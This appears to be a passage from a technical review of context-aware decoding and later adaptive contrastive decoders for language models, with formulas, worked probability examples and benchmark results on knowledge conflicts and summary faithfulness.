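Experiments on knowledge conflict compare a model's answers with and without a passage, and some decoding methods make the same comparison for each token. The best known is context-aware decoding (CAD). Before choosing each token, it runs the model with and without the source document in the prompt, then favours the tokens that the document made more likely. CAD needs no extra training, so anyone who can read a model's token scores can use it.

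### Earlier decoders that compared two predictions

Researchers first used such comparisons to make chatbots less dull. Conversation models of the mid-2010s often replied "I don't know", because that reply is fairly probable after almost any message. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, scored each possible reply by

log p(reply | message) − λ log p(reply)

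The second term, weighted by λ, penalises replies that are probable regardless of the message. When λ is 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information between message and reply, which measures how much the message raises the reply's probability. On film dialogue, the number of distinct word pairs per generated word rose from 0.014 to 0.066. But fluent sentences are also probable without any message, so the penalty could produce ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues therefore applied it only to the first few words.

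*Coherence boosting* (Malkin, Wang and Jojic, 2021) compared a model's predictions from the full text with its predictions from only the last few words. In one example dialogue, a speaker introduces herself as Natasha and is later asked for her name again. Given the whole dialogue, the model ranked "Alex" first at 1.9% and "Natasha" second at 1.7%. Given only the latest words, it gave "Natasha" 0.0042%. Multiplying the full-text probabilities, raised to the power 1.5, by the short-text probabilities, raised to the power −0.5, put "Natasha" first at 20.5%. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best exponent for the short-text probabilities was −0.6 for the smallest model and −0.2 for the largest, so larger models needed less correction to use distant text.

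In *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) penalised tokens that were likely without the document, but only when the summarisation model was uncertain. Using the human labels from Maynez and colleagues, they found that the model's probabilities were more spread out (had higher entropy) at the start of an unsupported span than at faithful words. When entropy exceeds a threshold, their decoder subtracts λ times the token's log probability under a separate language model that does not see the document.

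The effect on XSum was small. With BART, ROUGE-L stayed at 0.372, while one automatic measure of faithfulness rose from 0.126 to 0.128 and another fell from 0.232 to 0.227. The researchers did not have people rate the new summaries. They also used the same 500 labelled references to tune the threshold and to show that unsupported words lost probability. For an article about a driver who had killed a motorcyclist, the older TranS2S system with the new decoder wrote that he "crashed into a car which killed a couple".

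### The plausibility limit

Decoders that reward a ratio of two probabilities can favour absurd tokens. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) found this in *Contrastive Decoding* when they chose the tokens with the highest ratio of a large model's probability to a small model's. In one example, "1961" was a good next token, but the nonsensical "NetMessage" had the highest ratio. The large model gave "NetMessage" a probability of 3 in a billion and the small model gave it 8 in 100 trillion, so the ratio was nearly 40,000.

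Obvious tokens can score too low when ranked by the ratio of the two models' probabilities. After the first part of "unicorn", both models gave the second part a probability of about 0.99, so the ratio was close to 1, lower than that of many bad continuations.

Li and colleagues solved both problems with a plausibility limit, which removes every token whose probability under the large model is less than a tenth of the top token's. This removes "NetMessage", whose probability is far below the limit. In the "unicorn" case, the correct token has a probability of 0.99, so the limit is 0.099. No other token can reach that, so the correct token is chosen whatever its ratio.

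### How CAD combines the two predictions

CAD, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, compares a model's with-document and without-document predictions. Both continue from the question or instruction and the text written so far. The ratio of the two probabilities for a token y shows how much the document raised or lowered it. CAD multiplies the with-document probability by this ratio, raised to the power of a contrast strength α:

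p_CAD(y) ∝ p_with(y) × [p_with(y) / p_without(y)]^α

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to one. Collecting the powers gives

p_CAD(y) ∝ p_with(y)^(1+α) / p_without(y)^α

and taking logarithms gives a score for each token:

(1 + α) ln p_with(y) − α ln p_without(y)

The logarithm of a probability is the token's logit minus a constant that is the same for the whole vocabulary. These constants cancel in the rescaling, which leaves the form that programs use:

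p_CAD = softmax[(1 + α) z_with − α z_without]

Here z_with and z_without are the logits from the two runs. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Some image generators use the same formula to make a picture match its description more closely.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the method with a document saying that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, Meta's LLaMA model still answered "Two". The correct answer is still three, because Argentina lost the 2026 final to Spain (PBS News, *PHOTOS*, 2026). The probabilities below are invented and assume that the model can give only three answers.

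| | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| With the document | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Ratio | 0.625 | 4 | 1 |
| CAD, α = 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| CAD, α = 1 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The document makes "Three" four times as likely, but greedy decoding still picks "Two" because the model strongly preferred it without the document. At α = 0.5, the weights before rescaling are 0.50 × 0.625^0.5 = 0.395 for "Two", 0.40 × 4^0.5 = 0.8 for "Three" and 0.1 for "Four". Dividing each by their sum, 1.295, gives the probabilities in the table.

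The two leading answers tie when 0.50 × 0.625^α = 0.40 × 4^α. This happens at

α = ln(0.50 / 0.40) / ln(4 / 0.625) = 0.223 / 1.856 ≈ 0.12

Any higher contrast strength makes greedy decoding answer "Three".

CAD is closely related to the chatbot score from 2015. Dividing CAD's score by 1 + α gives ln p_with − λ ln p_without, where λ = α / (1 + α), without changing which token ranks first. With greedy decoding, CAD at α = 1 therefore chooses the same token as a mutual-information score with λ = 0.5. With sampling, the factor 1 + α also sharpens the distribution.

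*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes CAD as going beyond the model's prediction with the document, moving further from its prediction from memory. In the example, CAD gives "Three" a probability of 0.62 at α = 0.5, although neither original prediction gives it more than 0.40. CAD also amplifies the document's effect on the token that ends a text, so the output can be cut short if the document makes stopping more likely, or run on too long if it makes stopping less likely.

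CAD also relies on the document being correct. As Huang points out, if a passage contains a wrong date, that date may be the token that gains most from it. For the museum document, CAD would tend to strengthen 1899 as the year the Eiffel Tower was completed, which is faithful to the document but false.

The published formula has no plausibility limit, but absurd tokens are less of a danger because the formula includes the with-document probability as well as the ratio. If "NetMessage" had the same two probabilities with and without a document, its weight before rescaling would be about 0.0000006 at α = 0.5 and 0.0001 at α = 1. The risk therefore grows with the contrast strength, especially with sampling, where many such tokens can add up.

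### The original trial

Shi and colleagues tested CAD on eight models from four families. For summaries of CNN/Daily Mail and XSum articles, they set α to 0.5 and used top-p sampling with p = 0.9. For three short-answer datasets, they set α to 1 and used greedy decoding. The first, NQ-Swap, replaces the answer in each passage, and the second uses ordinary passages from Natural Questions. The third, MemoTrap, asks for an unusual ending to a well-known phrase, such as ending "Better late than never" with "early" instead. For MemoTrap, CAD treats the instruction as the document and removes it for the second prediction.

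The table shows scores with ordinary decoding and then with CAD. The summary columns use FactKB, a classifier that predicts whether a summary is faithful to its article. The other columns show the percentage of exact matches.

| Model | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum | NQ-Swap | Ordinary questions | MemoTrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B | 77.8 → 84.1 | 47.2 → 64.9 | 18.8 → 36.9 | 29.2 → 32.2 | 32.5 → 44.5 |
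| OPT 30B | 81.7 → 87.0 | 38.2 → 45.6 | 14.7 → 29.0 | 29.4 → 35.5 | 28.4 → 41.0 |
| GPT-Neo 3B | 80.5 → 87.5 | 54.0 → 65.1 | 19.1 → 41.2 | 31.9 → 39.9 | 22.5 → 47.3 |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 68.3 → 77.5 | 42.2 → 63.3 | 16.1 → 36.8 | 22.8 → 32.1 | 37.1 → 57.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | 80.2 → 90.8 | 53.5 → 73.4 | 11.7 → 36.7 | 22.3 → 33.6 | 23.8 → 57.1 |
| LLaMA 30B | 76.8 → 87.8 | 47.7 → 66.4 | 9.6 → 37.7 | 23.8 → 34.0 | 25.8 → 50.6 |
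| FLAN-T5 3B | 90.2 → 93.9 | 31.9 → 35.9 | 71.4 → 73.3 | 81.8 → 80.3 | 69.2 → 72.2 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 90.4 → 93.1 | 29.8 → 35.0 | 73.0 → 77.1 | 85.5 → 82.5 | 82.0 → 88.7 |

Context-aware decoding (CAD) almost quadrupled LLaMA 30B's score on NQ-Swap, but the model still failed to give the passage's answer 62% of the time. The two FLAN-T5 models, the only instruction-tuned models tested, were already much better at using the passage without CAD and gained far less from it.

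The FLAN-T5 models also lost accuracy on ordinary questions. Shi and colleagues attribute this to FLAN-T5's training, which included Natural Questions. The formula suggests how such a loss can happen. Suppose the Argentina document is in the prompt and the correct answer is three. Without the document, the model assigns "Three" a probability of 0.90 and "1978" a probability of 0.01. With the document, "Three" falls to 0.60 and "1978" rises to 0.30, because the document mentions that year. Ordinary greedy decoding would still choose "Three". At α = 0.5, however, CAD gives "1978" a weight of 1.64 and "Three" only 0.49, so it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The plausibility limit doesn't exclude "1978", because 0.30 is well above a tenth of 0.60.

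The trial also included OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. CAD helped models of every size about equally on CNN/Daily Mail, but it helped larger models more on NQ-Swap and MemoTrap. This fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that larger models relied more on memory. Whitammer and colleagues had found that larger models needed less contrast, but their test rewarded attention to distant text and did not use text that contradicted what the model had memorised.

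The evidence on summaries is weaker than that on conflicts because it consists of automatic scores. ROUGE-L rose for every model, from 25.8 to 31.8 for LLaMA 30B on CNN/Daily Mail. But these scores may be higher for summaries that stay close to the article's wording, which context-aware decoding (CAD) would tend to produce. Less random sampling may also account for part of the gain.

Two summaries of an XSum article about the death of an actor called Lally illustrate the intended effect. With ordinary decoding, the summary began "Westminister actor Pat Lally" and gave his age as 82, details that were not in the article. With CAD, the summary called him "Actor Lally, best known for Glenroe and Ballykissangel", two series that the article named.

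### Query-focused summaries

In *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization*, Xu (2023) repeated the news trials and added trials on summaries that answer a question, using Debatepedia, an encyclopedia of debates, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Six of the eight models had about 7 billion parameters, and the other two were the FLAN-T5 models from the original trial. The table gives averages over all eight models at three contrast strengths, where α = 0 is ordinary decoding.

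| Dataset | FactKB, α = 0 | FactKB, α = 0.3 | FactKB, α = 0.5 | ROUGE-L, α = 0 | ROUGE-L, α = 0.3 | ROUGE-L, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debatepedia | 32.7 | 38.1 | 38.7 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 13.0 |
| PubMedQA | 89.1 | 91.7 | 93.3 | 24.0 | 23.4 | 23.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 85.2 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 25.8 | 27.4 | 27.3 |
| XSum | 50.1 | 58.0 | 58.1 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.4 |

At α = 0.3, the main setting, CAD raised FactKB scores for all eight models on XSum and for six on CNN/Daily Mail. The other two, both FLAN-T5 models, lost about half a point there, although they had gained on the same dataset in the original trial.

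On the question-based datasets, FactKB scores rose with the contrast strength while ROUGE-L scores fell. Xu suggests that the reference summaries are so heavily reworded that staying closer to the document reduces the overlap with them. The FactKB gains are harder to trust on these datasets because Shi and colleagues chose the metric for its agreement with human judgments on the two news datasets, which doesn't establish that it works on debates or medical research.

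In some cases, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of decoder. On CNN/Daily Mail, CAD raised the base Mistral 7B model's FactKB score from 78.5 to 84.0, but the instruction-tuned version scored 93.1 with ordinary decoding. On PubMedQA, CAD raised the base model's score from 67.9 to 75.7, while the instruction-tuned version scored 97.5 with ordinary decoding.

CAD was also slower, since it runs the model twice for each token. On a single graphics card, the time per token rose from 0.042 to 0.077 seconds.

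### Which errors CAD can reach

Context-aware decoding (CAD) lowers the probability of tokens that would be likely without the document, so it works best on errors that come from the model's memory. Many of these errors are extrinsic, such as a remembered age or place name, while others contradict the document. LLaMA's answer "Two" is an intrinsic error under most definitions, but CAD can correct it because the wrong number comes from memory.

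CAD is much less useful when the model misreads the document. Suppose the model confuses the length of the museum's exhibition with the age limit for free entry and, after "The exhibition will run for", assigns probabilities of 0.665 to "twelve", 0.245 to "four" and 0.090 to "ten". Without the document, it assigns one third to each word. These equal probabilities don't affect the ranking, and CAD at α = 0.5 raises the wrong answer, "twelve", to 0.785. Lowering the temperature to 2/3 would have the same effect. CAD could correct the mistake only if the model also gave "twelve" a high probability without the document.

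CAD can also fail to remove an addition once a sentence has started to make it. Suppose a summary of the museum document has reached "The Eiffel Tower stands in". With the document, the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97 and "Leeds" 0.03, because the museum is in Leeds. Without it, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.0001. At α = 0.5, "Paris" remains the most probable token, so greedy decoding completes the unsupported claim. At α = 1, "Leeds" rises to about 0.90, and CAD turns a true addition into a false statement. A plausibility limit of one tenth would exclude "Leeds", but the decoder would then choose "Paris". To remove the claim, the decoder has to prevent the sentence from starting or go back and rewrite it. Huang similarly notes that changing the continuation after a wrong name may only produce a fluent sentence about the wrong person.

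Extrinsic errors, CAD's main target, are common enough to be worth reducing. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) reports that they make up 95% of all faithfulness errors in summaries of whole books. But the model may give these additions a low probability without the document. For example, an article about a fire makes the word "injured" more likely even if it says nothing about injuries. The ratio of the word's probability with the article to its probability without it is then high, so CAD may encourage the addition.

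In *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024) suspected that a document's topic prompts the model to write whatever is usual for that topic. They therefore designed a decoder that compares the full prediction with one based on the topic alone. In the fire example, the topic alone would already make "injured" likely, so the word would gain little from the comparison. The decoder improved faithfulness scores on XSum.

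### Trials on newer models

All eight models in the original trial date from 2023 or earlier and are now obsolete. Later trials mostly use small and medium-sized models with published weights, because CAD needs the model's scores for the whole vocabulary. *PrefixNLI* (2025) uses CAD as a baseline on Llama 3.2 1B, with the original settings and the words "[Text omitted]" in place of the document. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) still tests summarisation on CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, with models including Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B.

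*Delta* (Huang and Chen, 2025) replaces the without-document prediction with one made from a prompt that has a random 70% of its tokens hidden, and adds a plausibility limit of one tenth. In a test of Llama 3.1 8B with greedy decoding, on a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, correct refusals rose from 23.6% to 38.2%, while exact matches on answerable questions fell from 59.1% to 57.5%. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the method helped with sampling but not with greedy decoding.

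*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent test of CAD. It averages results from four Qwen3 models (1.7 to 14 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. FaithEval scores are accuracy, and the others are F1.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | CAD |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, altered passages | 56.9 | 62.4 |
| FaithEval, counterfactual passages | 63.6 | 73.7 |
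| NQ-Swap, original passages | 76.0 | 72.5 |
| SQuAD | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| HotpotQA, which requires two facts and includes distractors | 63.5 | 60.8 |

CAD therefore still helps when passages contradict the model's memory, though even without it the newer models follow altered passages much more often than the older ones did. On ordinary passages, CAD lowered the average by 2.1 points. In the 2023 trial, such losses occurred only with the FLAN-T5 models, which already answered well. Lee and colleagues found that CAD turned 12.2% of correct answers on ordinary passages into wrong ones, more than sampling a second ordinary answer would. The losses were larger when the model also gave the correct answer a high probability without the passage, as in the "1978" example.

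In one case, a passage said that the University of Connecticut's women's basketball team held "the two longest winning streaks", the longer of which was 111 games. Asked how many games in a row the team had won, Qwen3 8B gave the correct answer, "111", with ordinary sampling but answered "two" with CAD. Both numbers are in the passage, so the error CAD introduced was intrinsic.

The results also varied between model families. On a combined score that weighted altered and ordinary passages equally, CAD raised Qwen3 32B from 72.3 to 74.4 and left Llama 3.1 70B unchanged at 68.9. It lowered OLMo 2 13B from 68.6 to 60.1 and Yi 1.5 9B from 67.9 to 64.2. The researchers used the same contrast strength for every model, so a weaker setting might have suited OLMo 2 and Yi 1.5 better.

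## Trials of decoders that adjust the contrast at each token

Context-aware decoding (CAD) applies the same contrast strength to every token, whether or not the document and the model's memory disagree. This helps when a passage contradicts memory, but it also makes some correct answers wrong. Since 2024, researchers have proposed rules that reset the strength before each token. Most measure how far the predictions with and without the document differ, or how confident each prediction is.

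### One formula for the whole family

Jiang and colleagues showed in June 2026 that most of these rules are special cases of one formula:

p_τ(y) ∝ p_without(y)^(1−τ) × p_with(y)^τ

Setting τ to 0 uses the model's memory alone, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary decoding with the document. Values in between combine the two. Above 1, the exponent on the memory distribution is negative, so the formula penalises tokens that are likely from memory alone. CAD with contrast strength α is the case τ = 1 + α.

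The formula also shows when a decoder will change its mind between two tokens, a and b. Let L_without be ln[p_without(a) / p_without(b)], which is positive when memory prefers a, and define L_with in the same way for the with-document prediction. The combined preference is (1 − τ) L_without + τ L_with, a straight line in τ. It crosses zero at

τ* = L_without / (L_without − L_with)

The decoder scores token a above token b on one side of τ* and below it on the other. If memory and ordinary reading rank the two tokens differently, τ* lies between 0 and 1.

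Jiang and colleagues apply this to what they call correction, where the model's memory is wrong and the document is right. They conclude that the switch to the right token always happens below τ = 1. But their proof assumes that the model, given the document, already gives the right token the highest probability, so greedy decoding would choose it without any contrast.

The Argentina example from the trials of CAD does not meet that assumption. The document supports "Three", but even with the document in its input, the model gives "Two" a probability of 0.50 and "Three" only 0.40. With "Three" as token a, L_without is ln(0.10 / 0.80) = −2.079 and L_with is ln(0.40 / 0.50) = −0.223, so τ* is 1.12. No compromise between the two predictions gives the right answer here, so a contrast is needed. The proof therefore does not cover the kind of error that CAD was designed to fix.

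The same linear relation applies to the choice between stopping and continuing. Suppose a model has just written a correct answer. It gives stopping a probability of 0.6 and continuing 0.4 with the document, and 0.8 and 0.2 without it. Ordinary greedy decoding stops, but CAD at α = 1 gives stopping a weight of 0.6² / 0.8 = 0.45 and continuing 0.4² / 0.2 = 0.80, so it continues.

In tests by Jiang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B answered "Sudan" at τ = 0.75 when asked which country has the most pyramids, but at τ = 2 it copied a whole sentence from the passage. Qwen2.5 7B instead stopped too early, cutting "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander". Mistral 7B produced strings of underscores, which a plausibility limit would probably have prevented. On questions where the model's memory and the document were both right, exact-match scores fell from 81–87% at τ = 0.75 to 21–36% at τ = 2. Much of the damage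 from strong contrast measured in these tests therefore concerns where the answer ends, since exact match gives no credit for a right answer inside a long sentence.

### A mistaken document

Now suppose the document wrongly says that Argentina has won five World Cups. The probabilities below are invented, like those in the original example.

| | Three (true) | Five (the document's error) | Other |
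|---|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| With the document | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| CAD, α = 1 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

The document makes "Five" twenty times as likely, and CAD raises it from a fairly close second place to near certainty. "Five" becomes the preferred answer when τ exceeds τ* = 1.09. To get the true answer, a decoder needs τ below 1.09 here and above 1.12 when the document is correct, so no fixed value of τ works for both.

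This is a problem only if the aim is a true answer. "Five" is false but faithful, so a user who wants to know what the document says should get that answer. A decoder judged on faithfulness alone could use any τ above 1.12 and pass both cases. The rules below differ partly because their designers had different aims, and the tests differ in which answer counts as correct.

### COIECD: limits based on entropy

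Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, proposed COIECD, which can treat two tokens differently at the same step. Their premise is that a passage that agrees with memory should look natural to the model, so its tokens should be about as surprising as the model expects. The surprise of a token is −ln p_with(y). The expected surprise is the entropy H of the without-document prediction. The method turns the difference into a score that sums to one over the vocabulary:

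d(y) = softmax[−ln p_with(y) − H]

Tokens whose d lies between two limits count as free of conflict. At the published setting, the upper limit is a quarter of the largest d and the lower limit is four times the smallest, though the lower limit applies only if more than one token falls below it. Tokens inside the limits start from memory and get the score

ln p_without(y) + α [ln p_with(y) − ln p_without(y)]

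Tokens outside the limits get the full CAD score. In the common formula, τ is α for tokens inside the limits and 1 + α for tokens outside. Yuan and colleagues used α = 1, which amounts to ordinary decoding inside the limits and strong contrast outside them.

The entropy H is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax, leaving d proportional to 1 / p_with(y). The limits therefore depend only on the with-document prediction. If a second token has more than a quarter of the top token's probability, both fall outside the limits and receive the contrast; otherwise, the top token keeps its ordinary score. This test detects whether the model is undecided after reading the document, which can happen with or without a conflict.

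In both World Cup cases, the two leading answers are close enough to fall outside the limits. COIECD therefore gives the same answers as CAD, "Three" with the correct document and "Five" with the incorrect one.

Yuan and colleagues sorted ordinary questions by whether the passage conflicted with the model's memory. The table shows exact-match scores for Llama 2 13B. For the altered passages, the swapped-in answer counts as correct.

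| Test | Ordinary | CAD | COIECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, conflict | 38.5 | 40.5 | 39.9 |
| Natural Questions, no conflict | 73.1 | 67.5 | 72.4 |
| SQuAD, conflict | 48.8 | 51.6 | 52.0 |
| SQuAD, no conflict | 80.5 | 78.5 | 80.7 |
| Altered passages | 61.7 | 68.8 | 68.3 |

COIECD kept most of CAD's gains and avoided most of its losses. On natural conflicts, COIECD gained only 1.4 points on Natural Questions and 3.2 on SQuAD, compared with 6.6 on altered passages. When the passages came from a search system and often lacked the answer, COIECD scored 16.8% on conflicting questions, the same as ordinary decoding, and CAD scored 16.2%.

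COIECD's advantage over CAD largely disappeared on newer models. In a test of six models by Lee and colleagues, COIECD gained 7.7 points on passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training and lost 1.9 on ordinary ones, while CAD gained 7.8 and lost 2.1.

### AdaCAD: strength set by disagreement

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *ADACAD*, kept CAD's formula but replaced the fixed α with a measure of how much the two predictions differ, called Jensen-Shannon divergence. If M is the average of the two predictions, the strength at each step is

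α = ½ Σ p_with log₂(p_with / M) + ½ Σ p_without log₂(p_without / M)

where each sum runs over the vocabulary. It is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common. The idea is to contrast strongly where the document changes the prediction a lot, and to leave the other tokens almost alone.

With the correct World Cup document, the average of the two predictions is 0.65 for "Two", 0.25 for "Three" and 0.10 for "Four". The two sums are 0.082 and 0.107, so α, which is their average, is about 0.09. This is below the 0.12 required to switch the answer to "Three", so AdaCAD answers "Two", with a probability of 0.46 against 0.44 for "Three".

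The mistaken document changes the prediction more, because the model gave "Five" almost no probability from memory. The contrast strength rises to 0.19, well above the 0.09 at which the preference switches, and "Five" becomes the preferred answer with a probability of 0.56. AdaCAD thus fails to correct the model when the document is right and causes an error when the document is wrong. A statement that contradicts a well-known fact produces a large divergence and therefore a strong contrast, whether the statement is new information or a misprint.

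Wang and colleagues tested four base models, from Mistral 7B to Llama 3 70B. The table gives exact-match scores averaged over the four models. Its last column covers five ordinary question sets.

| Decoder | NQ-Swap | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 53.8 | 60.5 |
| CAD, α = 1 | 76.6 | 42.0 |
| COIECD | 56.6 | 58.0 |
| AdaCAD | 66.9 | 60.7 |

AdaCAD gained about 13 points on NQ-Swap, compared with 23 for CAD. Unlike CAD, it did not lower scores on ordinary questions, but it barely raised them. Nearly all of its average improvement over greedy decoding comes from NQ-Swap, the only test with altered passages.

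Part of AdaCAD's lead over CAD comes from running CAD with α = 1, which suits NQ-Swap. When Wang and colleagues tuned α separately for each ordinary dataset on Llama 3 8B, they chose 0.25 or 0.5, and CAD's average rose to 59.2%. AdaCAD averaged 62.6% on the same datasets without tuning, slightly below greedy decoding at 62.9%.

The researchers also tested whether the strength follows the amount of conflict. They removed the conflict from 500 questions by rewriting each passage to contain Llama 3 70B's own answer. The highest strength within an answer averaged 0.28 on these passages and 0.45 on NQ-Swap. The strength was lower without conflict, as it should be, but 0.28 is still more than enough to change a close decision. Accuracy on the rewritten passages fell slightly, from 88.2% with greedy decoding to 86.4% with the adjusted contrast, compared with 64.0% for CAD.

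For summaries, Wang and colleagues set a minimum strength of 0.3, because the two predictions hardly differ at the start of a long text, where the wording tends to be generic. With this minimum, AdaCAD is CAD with a moderate strength that sometimes rises. The researchers measured faithfulness with AlignScore, a trained model's estimate of how well a source supports a text. The figures are for Llama 3 70B, and CAD used α = 0.5.

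| Summaries | Greedy | CAD | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 91.4 | 91.0 | 95.0 |
| XSum | 85.3 | 84.3 | 85.8 |
| TofuEval, main topics | 81.6 | 87.3 | 88.1 |
| TofuEval, marginal topics | 61.2 | 73.6 | 75.8 |

The largest gains were on the marginal topics, where models tend to add material from memory. In one example, a council meeting only introduced a budget report for 2016. With greedy decoding, the model wrote that the report covered the year ended 30 September 2016, a date not in the transcript, while with AdaCAD it wrote only that the council had received the report. CAD produced most of the same improvement on these topics, so AdaCAD's variable strength accounts for little of it.

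### CoCoA: several signals of confidence

Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, argued that one measure of disagreement can't separate a useful signal from noise. Their decoder combines three quantities at each step:

- D, the Rényi divergence between the two predictions, another measure of disagreement, which at their setting is more sensitive to unlikely tokens;
- ΔH, the fall in entropy when the model reads the document, which is positive if the document makes it more certain;
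- m, the gap between the two highest with-document probabilities.

The published rule first computes a conflict score s = σ(D + ΔH), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. It then sets the weight on the document to

τ = σ(5 ln m + ln[(1 − s) / s])

According to the accompanying text, high conflict should move this weight towards 1. The formula lowers it instead, because ln[(1 − s) / s] equals −(D + ΔH), which falls as conflict rises. The weight also can't exceed 1, so this formula never produces a contrast. In the two World Cup cases, m is only 0.10 and 0.15, which makes τ less than 0.0001, so the decoder would ignore the document and answer from memory.

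According to Jiang and colleagues, the published CoCoA code fixes τ at 1.5 by default, which makes it CAD with α = 0.5, without the adaptive part. In their tests of Llama 2 13B on three kinds of conflict, CoCoA and CAD with α = 0.5 had the same scores to two decimal places.

This makes CoCoA's results hard to interpret. On the tests in the table above, Khandelwal and colleagues report averages of 82.2% on NQ-Swap and 67.2% on ordinary questions, far ahead of every other method on both. They also report that removing any of the three signals lowered accuracy, which could not happen if τ were fixed. Later trials did not reproduce this lead. Jiang and colleagues found that CoCoA did worse than greedy decoding on average for all four of their base models. On Qwen2.5 7B, it cut the exact-match score on HotpotQA from 29.0% to 6.8%.

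Another setting in the code affects short answers by blocking the end-of-text token until the model has written at least five tokens. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, found that removing this block raised Ministral 3 8B's accuracy on one set of questions from 22.2% to 63.2%. Even without the block, AdaCAD beat CoCoA on Natural Questions and two other ordinary sets with all three of their models.

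### NWCAD: one prediction or the other

Tao and Agrawal studied a failure they call neutral regression, in which a model answers a question correctly by itself but changes to a wrong answer when given a passage that adds nothing decisive. For example, a model correctly answered that the United States normalised relations with China on 1 January 1979. When given a passage in which the process "culminated in a major announcement in 1978", it answered 1978 with ordinary decoding and with CAD, AdaCAD and CoCoA.

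The contrast can also cause the failure when ordinary decoding would have avoided it. According to one passage, Michael Gambon took over as Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model named Gambon with and without the passage, but all three contrastive decoders answered "Richard Harris".

To measure neutral regression, the researchers took questions that a model answered correctly and confidently without a passage. They added either a passage that restated the answer or a distracting passage, such as one that mentioned a nearby year. A third set contained questions that the model got wrong without a passage but right with a helpful one.

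They ran this comparison with ordinary prompts on three open models and two of OpenAI's, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2. All five lost accuracy on questions they had answered correctly without a passage, especially when the passage was a distractor. All five also gained accuracy with helpful passages. The choice of questions explains part of the pattern, because accuracy that starts at 100% can only fall. Still, the losses with distractors show that the problem exists in much stronger models than those in most decoding trials. The researchers couldn't test the decoders on the OpenAI models, which don't expose the token scores that the decoders need.

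Some distractors also contain false answers. One passage gave 1780 as the year by which all the states had ratified the Articles of Confederation and put the new government into operation, but the correct date is 1 March 1781. A model that changes its answer to 1780 becomes less factual while remaining faithful to the passage.

NWCAD, the decoder that Tao and Agrawal published in April 2026, mostly avoids mixing the two predictions. At each token it applies the first of these rules that fits:

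1. If the divergence is at most 0.3 and the top without-document token leads the second by at least 0.30, use the without-document prediction.
2. If the top with-document token leads the second by at least 0.05, use the with-document prediction.
3. Otherwise, use a contrastive decoder, normally CoCoA.

If the first rule applies at every step, greedy decoding always reproduces the answer the model would have given without the passage. This preserves both correct and wrong memories. In both World Cup cases the divergence is below 0.3 and memory leads by at least 0.70, so NWCAD answers "Two" when given the correct document and "Three" when given the mistaken one.

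NWCAD can also give a wrong answer where greedy decoding with the document would give the right one. Suppose the correct document had a stronger effect on the model, giving "Three" a probability of 0.55 and "Two" 0.35, while the probabilities from memory stayed the same. Greedy decoding would answer "Three". But the divergence would be only 0.19, so NWCAD would still use the probabilities from memory and answer "Two".

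The third rule, which calls the contrastive decoder, hardly matters in practice. NWCAD used it for only 1% to 2% of tokens across six tests. On NQ-Swap, NWCAD took 60% of tokens from the with-document prediction and 38% from memory. In a small trial on Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the contrast with the ordinary with-document prediction left the scores almost unchanged. These results are evidence against the earlier methods' assumption that a decoder has to blend or exaggerate the predictions at every step.

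The size of the benefit is less certain. In the main results, Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.2% on exact match with ordinary decoding and 66.0% with NWCAD on questions with distractors, including those it could not answer alone. In the small trial, which used 100 such questions, the scores were 29% and 31%. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers by meaning, the scores were 51.3% and 52.2%. Tao and Agrawal also chose the thresholds on the same controlled questions they used to demonstrate the method.

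Lee and colleagues found that NWCAD had almost no effect on their six models. It changed scores by 0.3 points on passages that contradicted the models' memory and by 0.1 on ordinary ones. It made few correct answers worse but fixed only 1.2% of the wrong answers on the contradictory passages, compared with 22.0% for CAD.

The thresholds can't remove the trade-off between resisting distractors and using helpful passages. In a test that used only the first rule, without ordinary reading or contrast, raising the divergence limit from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of correct answers that stayed correct despite a distractor from 78.6% to 94.4%, but reduced the share of helpful passages that led to a correct answer from 90.2% to 45.5%.

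### Adaptive Regime Routing

The decoder that Jiang and colleagues proposed, Adaptive Regime Routing, can move τ to either side of 1. It measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence s, as AdaCAD does, and then compares the highest probability in each prediction:

τ = 1 + s if the top with-document probability is higher, and τ = 1 − s otherwise

The rule is identical to AdaCAD when the document makes the model more confident, but moves the prediction back towards memory when it makes the model less confident.

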